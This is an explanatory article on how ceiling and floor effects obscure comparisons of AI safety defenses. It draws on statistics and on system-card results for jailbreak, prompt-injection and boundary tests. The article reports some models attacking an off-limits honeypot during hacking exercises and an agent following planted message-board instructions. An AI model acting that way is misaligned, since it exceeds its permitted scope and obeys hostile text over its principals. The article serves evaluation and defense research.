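# Ceiling and floor effects in tests of AI safety defenses

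## Why scores near 0% or 100% hide differences

A ceiling effect is the bunching of scores near the top of a scale, and a floor effect is the same bunching near the bottom. Both hide differences between the people or things being tested. AI safety researchers encounter these effects when they test a *defense*, which is anything meant to stop an AI system from behaving harmfully: safety training that teaches a language model to refuse certain requests, a filter on the model's inputs or outputs, or a limit on the actions of an agent (a model that can run programs, send email and so on). They usually report the results as percentages. When the percentages for all the defenses are close to 0 or close to 100, ranking the defenses is mostly guesswork.

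### One test, two models

Suppose a tester has two chat models, A and B, each with its own defense, and 100 requests, called *items*, for things that neither model should provide, such as working malware. The tester can send each item unchanged or combine it with an *attack*, a technique for getting past the defense, such as a rewording or a false pretext. A *judge*, which may be a person, a written rule or another model, then decides whether each reply counts as harmful.

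The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of items on which the attack obtains the forbidden result. The refusal rate is the share that the model declines. The two rates add up to 100% if every reply is either a clean refusal or a harmful answer. But a model may also agree to help and then produce something useless, and the judge's rule determines how such replies are counted. An ASR also depends on the *attempt budget*, which is the number of tries, or the amount of time or money, that the attacker may use on each item. A model that refuses a request once may answer its fiftieth rewording, so an ASR of 2% after a thousand tries indicates a much stronger defense than an ASR of 2% after one. Because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, careful testers also count *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests.

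In this example, the attacker has one try per item and a person judges the replies. Model A refuses 99 of the 100 plain requests and model B refuses all 100, so their attack success rates (ASRs) are 1% and 0%. This result gives little support for calling B safer or for calling the two equally safe, because they differ by a single reply that might go the other way if the test were run again.

Now the tester adds a strong attack to the same 100 requests. A refuses 50 of them and B refuses 73, so B is clearly ahead, though neither model has changed. With an even stronger attack, A refuses 1 request and B refuses 3, and the difference nearly disappears again, this time near 0%.

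### Where the idea comes from

An exam that everybody passes doesn't show which students know more. An adult IQ test has the same problem when given to four-year-olds, because nearly all of them, quick or slow, get the lowest possible score.

*Discovering highly gifted students* (Hansen, 1992) describes a ceiling effect that the psychologist Leta Hollingworth encountered in 1916. She tested a boy aged 8 years and 4 months, known in the literature as Child E, on the Stanford–Binet intelligence scale, which groups its items into levels by age. He passed every item at the 12-year level and earned another 27 months of credit on the higher levels, which went up to "Superior Adult". This gave him an IQ of 187. Hollingworth concluded that the test lacked questions hard enough for him and that 187 was too low, and she then gave him tests for college freshmen and army recruits.

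Hansen compares the problem to measuring 12-year-olds with a five-foot stick, which cannot distinguish a child who is five feet tall from one who is nearly seven feet tall. A harder test works like a longer stick. Hansen gives figures for pupils who had all scored at the 99th percentile on tests for their own school grade and then took the SAT, a college admission test scored from 200 to 800. Their mathematics scores spread over the entire scale, with 2% between 200 and 300, 40% between 410 and 500, and 1% above 700.

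The US Army encountered a floor effect during the First World War. Its main group test, the Army Alpha, required fluent English, and about 8% of the men who took it scored extremely poorly. According to Warne, Burton and colleagues (2019), in *Stephen Jay Gould’s Analysis of the Army Beta Test*, army psychologists devised a second test, the Beta, to give low scorers "a more favorable chance to show what they can do". It used mazes, pictures and number puzzles, and examiners explained it largely in pantomime. Men who had failed the Alpha often did much better on the Beta, but it had a floor too. In one group of examinees, all literate enough to have also taken the Alpha, the share scoring zero ranged from about 0.6% on the picture-completion part to about 9.7% on the part about fitting shapes together. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould later took the zeros as a sign that many men had not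 understood the instructions. Warne and colleagues reply that he overstated how common the zeros were. Either way, examiners cannot tell from a zero alone whether a man was unable to solve the puzzles or did not understand what to do.

### Robustness and the S-shaped curve

Both episodes depend on the difference between a score and the hidden quantity it is supposed to track, called the latent variable. According to Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, a measure becomes insensitive to changes in the latent variable when scores bunch near the top or bottom of the scale. For a defense, the latent variable is its *robustness*, or underlying strength. A refusal rate reflects robustness, but also how hard the requests were, which attack the tester used, how many tries the attacker had and how strict the judge was.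 In the three tests above, model A's refusal rate fell from 99% to 1% although neither A's nor B's robustness changed.

The usual way to connect the two is the logistic curve. Picture a graph with robustness along the bottom, counted relative to the difficulty of the test, and the refusal rate up the side. At the far left, where the test is much too hard for the defense, the curve runs almost flat just above 0%. It then climbs, is steepest at 50%, bends over, and runs almost flat again just below 100%, which it approaches without ever touching. The formula is

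p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where p is the refusal rate and x is robustness minus difficulty. A harder attack slides every model to the left by the same distance. Two models that stand a short way apart on the steep part of the curve get very different refusal rates, and the same two models on a flat part get nearly identical ones. The slope at any point is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in the middle and about 0.01 at a refusal rate of 99%. The curve is some 25 times flatter there.

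Reading the curve backwards gives the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A refusal rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and a logit of 0. At 95%, the odds are 19 to 1 and the logit is 2.94. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1 and the logit is 4.60. Unlike percentages, which stop at 0 and 100, logits have no upper or lower limit. An increase of one logit always multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, but the resulting change in percentage points depends on the starting rate.

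| Refusal rate of the weaker model | Refusal rate of a model one logit stronger | Extra refusals per 100 requests | Requests per model for the gap to stand out from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 23 | about 30 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3 | about 260 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 | about 1,300 |

The last column gives the number of requests at which the expected gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for 95% confidence, if each request is an independent trial. A standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. Even with that many requests, a test would detect the gap only about half the time. Chance errors shrink near the ends of the scale, but the gap shrinks faster, so the same difference in robustness takes about forty times as many requests to detect at 99% as at 50%.

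Šimkovic and Träuble define bunching formally. They convert a score to a scale with no limits, add a fixed improvement and convert it back. As the starting score approaches its limit, the change in the score approaches zero, however large the improvement.

A gap of 0.6 percentage points can matter for some uses of a model. Given a million harmful requests like those in the test, a model that refuses 99% of them gives about 10,000 harmful answers, while a model one logit stronger refuses about 99.6% and gives about 3,700.

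Converting scores to logits does not by itself recover the information lost when a test is too easy or too hard for the models taking it. A model that refuses 100 requests out of 100 has a logit of infinity, which is not a usable estimate. Just below 100, the conversion magnifies luck. One fewer refusal lowers a model's logit by 0.7 if it goes from 99 to 98, but by only 0.04 if it goes from 51 to 50. The logistic curve is also an assumption, although any S-shaped curve is enough to show why extreme percentages mislead. Šimkovic and Träuble show that many rising curves could link a limited scale to an unlimited one, and in their simulations statistical methods did best when the conversion suited the kind of data. A harder attack will also not always shift every model's logit by the same amount, since a developer may have built one defense specifically against that attack. Researchers can use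 item response theory, a family of statistical models that places test-takers and items on one scale, to check such assumptions against the pattern of passes and failures.

### Which end is the ceiling?

ASR and refusal rate move in opposite directions, so "ceiling" is ambiguous unless the score is named. A *ceiling in ASR* means that nearly every attack succeeds, which puts the measured robustness of the defenses at its floor. A *floor in ASR* means that almost no attack succeeds, which puts measured robustness at its ceiling. The arithmetic is the same at both ends, because the logit of 1% is the negative of the logit of 99%. The score is bounded but the strength of a defense is not, so a defense at a floor in ASR may be barely strong enough for the test or far stronger than it needed to be.

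### Three explanations for a tie

Two defenses may get the same score, or scores too close to tell apart, because they are similarly effective, because the test is too easy or too hard, or because the test is too small.

Two defenses that tie near 0% attack success rate (ASR) may be equally strong, for instance because their developers trained the models in much the same way. If so, they will still tie when the tester uses harder attacks and more items. A single tie near 0% is poor evidence that they are equally strong, since defenses of very different strength would also tie there.

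The test may instead be too easy or too hard, which is the ceiling or floor effect proper. A test of more suitable difficulty fixes this by moving scores towards the middle of the scale, as the strong attack did for A and B. Adding items of the same difficulty helps only slowly, as the table shows.

A test can also hide differences because it has too few items, and this can happen at any score. If one model refuses 48 out of 100 requests and another refuses 55, neither score is near 0% or 100%, but the seven-point gap is only about one standard error. In this case, adding items is the right solution. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks (standard sets of test items), of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

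*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* when the leading models score close to its ceiling and are statistically indistinguishable. The ceiling is based on the best score anyone has achieved, which may be well below 100%. If the models are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark *stagnated*. Possible causes of stagnation include noisy measurement and an insensitive benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that saturation and stagnation are often hard to separate in practice. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied, 29 had high or very high saturation on a formal index.

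With a very strong defense, harmful replies may be so rare that no practical number of test items would produce one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that there is a calculable harm rate above which finding no harmful replies on a benchmark of modest size is real evidence of safety. Below that rate, no feasible benchmark is large enough, and developers need another kind of evidence.

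A ceiling in the scores does not prove that the ceiling caused a tie. Šimkovic and Träuble describe an example from psychology. In 2008 Schnall reported that people judged moral wrongs less harshly after reading words connected with cleanliness. Another team repeated the experiment and found no difference between the groups. Schnall objected that many people in both groups had given the highest possible rating, which would have hidden any difference. The ratings were indeed higher than in the original study. But several reanalyses still found no effect, and in one simulation the replication had a 70 to 84% chance of detecting an effect of the original size despite the ceiling, so the ceiling probably did not cause the tie. Similarly, someone who blames a tie between two defenses on an easy test is predicting that a harder test will separate them, and still has to run the harder test to find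 out.

Sometimes a tester wants models to tie at 0% or 100%. Charles Darr of the New Zealand Council for Educational Research points out in *Hitting the roof* that whether a ceiling effect is a problem depends on what the results are for. A set of plain harmful requests that any competent defense should block makes a good minimum check before release. It stays useful even when every model passes, because a sudden failure would show that something had broken. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation of a valid benchmark can mean that the task is solved. For defenses, that conclusion holds only for the requests, attack and attempt budget used in the test, and an attacker can change all three.

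## Cases in which safety tests stopped separating systems

Developers and researchers have documented real cases of systems tying at both ends of the scale. The most detailed record comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It publishes a *system card* with each major model, describing the model's risks and test results. These cards show that OpenAI replaced one safety test after another as scores approached 100%.

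### OpenAI's standard test and its replacement

The cards regularly included the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, a set of requests for things that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful content or advice on committing crimes. A second language model judges the replies, and the score is the share it does not find unsafe, or the safe-reply rate for short.

OpenAI gave up on this test in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), writing that its recent models scored close to perfectly and that the test "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes in safety. GPT-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, did slightly worse than its predecessor, o3, on one category of personal-data requests and slightly better on another. OpenAI treated both differences as noise.

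The replacement, called the Production Benchmarks, consists of realistic conversations with several rounds of request and reply. The same month, OpenAI released two models that anyone can download and run, and the new test separated them from an older model, o4-mini, more clearly than the standard test did. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both generally scored within one or two percentage points of o4-mini on the standard test. On the Production Benchmarks, they tended to do significantly better, although the smaller one did worse than o4-mini on requests about violent crime.

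On the harder set, GPT-5-main, the faster version of GPT-5, did significantly better than GPT-4o in both categories of illicit advice but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI reviewed the exploitation failures by hand and judged them low in severity. It also noted that o4-mini had a similar score on threatening hate speech, 72.4%, which is far below the near-perfect results on the old test.

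By April 2026, OpenAI had run the Production Benchmarks on several generations of its reasoning models. The table shows safe-reply rates for seven of the nine categories in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 70.6% | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.2% |
| Violence | 80.0% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Hate | 80.8% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 86.8% |
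| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Violent illicit behavior | 95.5% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 99.0% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |

The harassment and violence scores are far enough from the floor and ceiling to show a change in either direction. The bottom two rows were already at or near the ceiling with GPT-5.1, so a test set that is hard on average can still contain categories that don't separate systems. OpenAI traced the drop in GPT-5.5's hate score to a judging problem with requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

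OpenAI kept scores below the ceiling by building the set around cases that its existing models handled badly. A model's replies vary from run to run. If a tester collects conversations in which a model failed, the same model will do somewhat better on them the second time, because some of the failures were due to chance. A successor benefits in the same way, so part of any gain over the models whose failures supplied the items may come from how the items were selected.

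The scores are also a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. GPT-5.5 gave an unsafe reply in about 18% of the harassment conversations. On a sample resembling everyday traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns would break the harassment policy, a rate some 300 times lower, though the company calls that estimate experimental. A test designed to rank models will usually make all of them look worse than they are in practice.

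### Why the scores cannot be joined into one long series

The Production Benchmarks don't show a reliable trend across cards because the scores for a single model change too much from one card to the next. In its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1's reasoning version a safe-reply rate of 93.0% on violence. Four months later, the same model's rate was 80.0%, as in the table above. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 95.3% to 87.7%. These shifts are larger than most of the differences between successive models.

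In *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August update of ChatGPT, OpenAI says that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models. It also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, judges and data change over time. Comparisons within a card are fair because OpenAI reruns the older models, but comparing scores across cards would require some link between the old and new items, as discussed in the section on test difficulty.

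The August card compares the versions of ChatGPT that answer with little or no reasoning. The original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 60.4% on gore, its June update scored 82.7%, and the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%. OpenAI found statistically significant differences between Sol and the June version on gore and sexual content, but not in the other six categories.

On extremism, the six models in the card scored 90.6%, 92.5% or 94.3%, which match 48, 49 and 50 safe replies out of 53. If the category has 53 conversations, the best and worst models differ by only two safe replies. The test may be too small to separate the models, in which case making it harder would be the wrong fix.

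In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation in this group. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, added to the card later that month, performed comparably to their GPT-5.6 counterparts on the Production Benchmarks. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still reported an evaluation with challenging prompts.

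Akhtar and colleagues call a category "stagnated" when two generations score the same on it, well below 100%. On the Production Benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Sol looks about as robust as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's jailbreak tests show a large difference between them.

### Jailbreaks and hidden instructions

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse. OpenAI used to test resistance to jailbreaks with an adaptation of StrongReject, an academic benchmark, by inserting known jailbreaks into the benchmark's harmful requests. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5-thinking gave safe replies to 99.9% of the prompts about violence, compared with 99.2% for o3. For nonviolent crime, the figures were 99.5% and 98.5%. OpenAI described the two models as generally on par.

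The failure rates of o3 and GPT-5-thinking were close in percentage points, but o3's was eight times as high on violence and three times as high on nonviolent crime. GPT-5-thinking also had lower failure rates in the other two categories, and this consistent lead could reflect a real difference in robustness. By the standard used in the earlier table of sample sizes, checking the violence gap alone would take about 700 prompts per model, and checking the smallest of the four gaps would take about 3,300.

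By December, OpenAI had removed the prompts on which all its models, including the old GPT-4o, were consistently safe, explaining in the card for GPT-5.2 that the test was otherwise "highly saturated". Removing such prompts spreads the scores out but adds almost no information. Suppose a set has 1,000 prompts, model A fails 20 of them, model B fails 10, and both are safe on the same 900. Their scores are 98% and 99%. After the tester deletes those 900 prompts, the scores are 80% and 90%, but B still leads by only ten prompts, and its lead measured in standard errors has barely changed, from about 1.8 to 2.0. Deleting easy prompts saves money on each run, but to learn more about A and B, the tester has to replace them with new prompts that are neither too easy nor too hard to separate the two models.

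Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced the StrongReject test with conversations in which an attacker can probe the model and change tactics. For GPT-6 Astra, it added a fixed set of jailbreaks, most of them produced by attacker models it had instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. The table shows the share of these attacks that each model refused, according to OpenAI.

| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
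|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 77.0% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

This test separates GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Sol by 80 percentage points on high-risk biology, although the two had comparable results on the Production Benchmarks. It can also rank the GPT-6 models. Luna does worse than Sol on biology but better on cybersecurity, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

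The table may overstate the gap between generations. OpenAI points out that low scores for the older models are to be expected, because the attackers targeted them. The choice of targets may also explain why GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer high-risk biology attacks than GPT-5.5 did. To check that Astra had not merely learned to recognize familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt during a conversation. These results make it likely that Astra is more robust than the earlier models.

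Tests of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material a model will read while working, such as an email or a web page, stopped separating systems even faster. In August 2026, every model in OpenAI's card resisted at least 99.8% of attacks arriving through connected services. A month later, OpenAI dropped that test and a similar one for search as saturated. It had introduced two newer tests with GPT-5.6, the previous generation. On the first, which is automated, Astra raised the rate of successful defense from 96.23% to 99.79%. On the second, where the user openly tries to override higher-priority instructions, Astra reached 99.99%, and OpenAI declared that test saturated too.

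Changing the attempt budget made the differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra visible again. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran 1,810 selected prompt injections against both models. It estimated a 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a given scenario would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, and an 8.5% chance for Astra.

Tests of whether an agent stays within its limits can also reach the end of their scale. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a second target, a *honeypot*, in the surrounding test system, where the models were not supposed to look. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in 59.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 19.7%. None of the three GPT-6 models attacked it, so the test could not separate them from one another.

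OpenAI warns that the zero result covers two planted services in unusual conditions and does not show that Astra would respect every boundary. Another test, which placed improper instructions on a message board that an agent could find while browsing, separated the new models. In runs where the agent found the board, GPT-6 Sol carried out the improper action 11% of the time and Astra never did.

### Anthropic's harder sets

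Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a similar change to its single-turn tests, in which the model gets one request and gives one reply. It added harder test sets with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to a secondhand summary, the later Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.14% on the harder set and 97.84% on the standard one.

If those figures are right, this model scored close to the ceiling on both sets and did slightly better on the one Anthropic intended to be harder. That can happen when item writers judge difficulty by which items an older model failed, or when a developer trains the new model on similar material. A set labeled as harder may therefore not be harder for the models being compared.

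### Defenses that fell from one extreme to the other

In research on defenses, the more dramatic cases are the opposite ones, in which nearly every attack succeeds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, using automated search and human effort, and reached success rates above 90% against most of them.

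The defenses' attack success rates were clustered near 0% in the original papers, and most were above 90% in the new study, so neither set of results is much use for ranking them. An attack of intermediate strength, like the one that separated models A and B, would have shown more about which defenses were better.

A very high ASR is more informative than a very low one, however. An ASR near zero shows only that the attacks in the test failed, and the designers of a defense have little incentive to look for better ones. An ASR above 90% shows that a working attack exists, which remains true even if later research finds a more efficient one. The study of the 12 defenses is therefore good evidence that most of them are weak against a capable and persistent attacker, even if it doesn't establish how they rank.

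In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a safeguard pipeline, a model with filters on its inputs and outputs. In the first round of tests, the pipeline reduced the attack success rate to 0% on a set of requests concerning catastrophic misuse. A stronger attack then succeeded 71% of the time on the same set, and still succeeded 33% of the time when the researchers developed it without access to the pipeline. The pipeline was the same in every test, so the 0% result was due to the weakness of the first attacks.

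### Is it worth ranking defenses that can be broken?

Many security researchers would object that the ranking of the 12 defenses hardly matters, because an attacker who wants something like instructions for a weapon needs to succeed only once. If a defense stops 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 79% chance of getting through in 15 attempts. One person's successful jailbreak can also circulate online. On this view, a defense is either broken or not, and ranking broken defenses only gives buyers false comfort.

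The objection is strongest for a defense that stands alone against a determined attacker. Most commercial systems combine several defenses. OpenAI, for example, describes layers of trained refusals, classifiers that check inputs and outputs, and later detection of abusive accounts. In such a system, the strength of even a weak layer can matter a good deal. Suppose a filter lets 10% of attacks through to the model behind it. If 90% of those succeed against the model, the overall ASR is 9%, and if 60% succeed, it is 6%. Most people would call both models broken, but a system with the second would have a third fewer successful attacks.

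That calculation assumes that an attack that gets past the filter is no more likely than other attacks to work on the model. The 71% that McKenzie and colleagues obtained is a reason not to rely on it, since their pipeline also had layers. The layers should be tested both separately and together.

SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with requests about evading biosecurity screening (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Every version with the full set of production safeguards refused all the requests. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Testing only the complete system would have shown perfect refusal before and after the update,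 and this ceiling would have hidden the early model's failure.

Degrees of failure also matter because some attackers will give up after a few failed attempts, and each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice the account. In Gray Swan's test, an attacker who stops after 15 attempts succeeds in about one scenario in four against GPT-5.6 Sol and one in twelve against Astra. For a patient attacker with plenty of money, Astra's stronger resistance mostly delays success.

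Developers also need to see small gains to make large ones. A team may try dozens of changes to a model's training, most of them useless and a few slightly helpful. If the test attack succeeds 99% of the time whatever the team does, the team can't tell the helpful changes from the useless ones and will probably discard both. With a somewhat weaker attack, the team could see which changes to build on.

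Skeptics reasonably object that small gains against a fixed attack are often illusory. The near-zero attack success rates originally reported for the 12 defenses also looked like progress. A gain should count only if it holds up against attacks that the developer did not train against, preferably ones that adapt to the new defense. Ranking imperfect defenses is worthwhile under that condition, but a high rank among broken defenses is still no reason to rely on one of them alone.

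### When an extreme score already answers the question

How much ceiling and floor effects matter depends on the decision. An extreme score is often enough to decide whether a model passes or fails. If a company will release a model only when a given attack succeeds less than 5% of the time, a model with an attack success rate (ASR) of 95% fails, and a better estimate of 93% or 98% would not change that. A model with an ASR of 0% passes, provided that the test has enough items, the attack resembles the expected threat and the result is genuine. A low ASR may not be genuine because refusal rates can fall sharply when a tester just rewords the prompts.

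A buyer choosing between two defenses should reject both if each has an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% and the chosen one would be the only barrier. If both are near 0% under an attack as strong as any the buyer expects, the buyer can reasonably decide on price, speed or over-refusal. But if the defense will be one of several layers, or will face millions of harmful requests, a difference too small for the test to show may still matter, and the buyer needs a more sensitive test. Over-refusal can also explain a good score. OpenAI notes that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

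An extreme score is almost never enough to track research progress, because it leaves no room for the next improvement to appear. It can also conceal a decline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, comments on OpenAI's November system card, in which the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time while the challenge grows, and so reads similar scores as a sign of losing ground. The scores alone cannot confirm this judgment about the trend, nor can they refute it if both generations are near the limit of the test. OpenAI did detect one decline in the new models, a loss of resistance to jailbreaks, and responded by adjusting the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests.

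## Checking whether a result can separate the defenses

When two defenses score near 0% or 100%, a tester can check with a few lines of arithmetic whether the test could have separated them. The calculation starts with the margin of error of a single score, because the usual formula for it is unreliable at the rates safety tests tend to produce.

### Margins of error near the limits

The textbook 95% confidence interval for a rate, often called the normal interval, is

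p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed rate and n is the number of items. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95 out of 100 repetitions of a test. For model A, which gave 1 harmful answer to 100 plain requests, the formula gives a range from −1% to 3%, although a rate can't be negative. For model B, which gave none, it gives 0% plus or minus nothing, as if 100 requests had proved that B never fails.

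If a defense has a true attack success rate (ASR) of 1%, about 37% of 100-item tests will record no successes and produce a zero-width interval that misses the true rate. The nominal 95% interval then contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Normal intervals from 100 items contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, slightly below the nominal 95%, but most of the simulated rates were far from 0 and 1.

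Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is centered on the rate one would get after adding about two imaginary failures and two imaginary successes to the data, so its width is never zero. It gives a failure rate of 0.2% to 5.4% for model A and 0% to 3.7% for model B. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary.

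When a test records no failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate is easy to work out by hand. The probability that a defense with a true failure rate of p has no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. At 95% confidence, a tester who sees 0 failures in 300 trials therefore can't exclude a true rate of about 1%, and one who sees 0 failures in 100 trials can't exclude a rate of about 3%.

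All these formulas assume independent trials, but trials in safety tests are often not independent. Test writers produce many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one version will probably fail on others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

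Repeated runs of the same prompt cause the same problem. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play games, compared Wilson intervals with intervals that accounted for trials sharing a prompt and a game. The adjusted intervals were typically 4.1 times as wide, as one would expect from a seventeenth of the data.

Readers can't make this correction if a developer leaves out the counts. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, which gives an exact interval of 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which matters more to users than the share of prompts.

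### How many items a comparison needs

Separating two defenses takes more data than putting a bound on one. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two defenses with true attack success rates p₁ and p₂, tested on separate sets of independent trials, the number of trials needed for each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

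The constant 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and the usual 5% significance level.

| ASR of the weaker defense | ASR of the stronger defense | Trials per defense |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | about 55 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,670 |
| 1% | 0.1% | about 1,060 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 |

Each halving of the ASR is harder to detect than the last. Detecting even a tenfold difference, between 1% and 0.1%, takes about 1,060 trials per defense. With that many trials, about 11 attacks should succeed against one defense and 1 against the other. With counts this small, an exact test is safer than the normal approximation, though its power is slightly lower, at about 78%.

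Few public test sets are this large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates the power of eight well-known sets to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, with 520 harmful prompts, has a power of 22.6%, and HarmBench, with 400, has 18.7%. The largest set, with 2,100 items, has 59.3%. The same sets can still help put an upper bound on a single model's harm rate. For example, no harmful responses on AdvBench would suggest a rate below about 0.57%, if the prompts were independent.

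Researchers often use only part of a set. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, list published experiments with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. They also reexamine an OpenAI paper reporting that its o1 model refused more harmful requests than existing models and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones. Reading the counts off a chart, they estimate that o1 handled 274 of 313 harmful requests correctly and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 247. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time (a *p-value* of 0.004). On the 250 harmless requests, the estimated counts were 232 for o1 and 222 for Claude, with a p-value of 0.12.

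The public data therefore supported only half of the claim. Beyer and colleagues still accept the paper's conclusion because OpenAI also had larger internal test sets. Even the supported half depended on an automated judge, and the gap shrank to two percentage points with human judges.

Adding more items to a test does not remove the variation caused by differences in how researchers run it. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same 100 requests, up to 250 search steps per request and an automated judge. They varied only technical details, such as the template that formats the conversation and the model's numerical precision. Among reasonable setups that included the recommended system prompt, the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. A confidence interval does not account for this variation, so a 10-point gap between defenses tested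 in two laboratories may come entirely from the setup.

Beyer and colleagues also make the case for small test sets. Strong attacks can need hundreds of thousands of computations per prompt, so requiring thousands of prompts would exclude many academic groups. A small set is enough when the effect is large. For example, another team needed only 50 requests to show convincingly that it could break leading models, because its attacks nearly always succeeded. This argument works well for a paper showing that an attack exists, but it is much weaker for a paper claiming that one good defense is slightly better than another, because the expected effect is small.

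### Comparing defenses on the same items

The sample sizes above are for defenses tested on separate items. Testers usually give both defenses the same items, which allows a more precise comparison. An item doesn't help rank the defenses if the attack gets past both or neither, so *McNemar's test* counts only the items where one defense holds and the other fails. If the two defenses are equally robust, each of these items is like a fair coin toss, and the p-value is the chance that this many tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed results.

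Suppose two defenses are tested on the same 1,000 items, and an attack gets past defense A on 20 of them and past defense B on 10. A test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.07, however much the two sets of failures overlap. If B failed only on items that A also failed, the results differ on ten items, all in B's favor, and a paired test gives a p-value of 0.002. If the two defenses failed on entirely different items, the results differ on 30 items, 20 of them in B's favor, and the paired p-value is 0.10. The failure rates are 2% and 1% in both cases, so readers need the item-by-item results to tell whether the difference is convincing.

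With five disagreements, the p-value is 0.06 even if all five favor the same defense. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least six, however many items the test contains. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents handle authorization, runs each comparison on 45 scenarios and reports how its power depends on the number of disagreements. Six out of 45 is 13 percentage points, so no smaller difference can be significant in a single comparison of that size.

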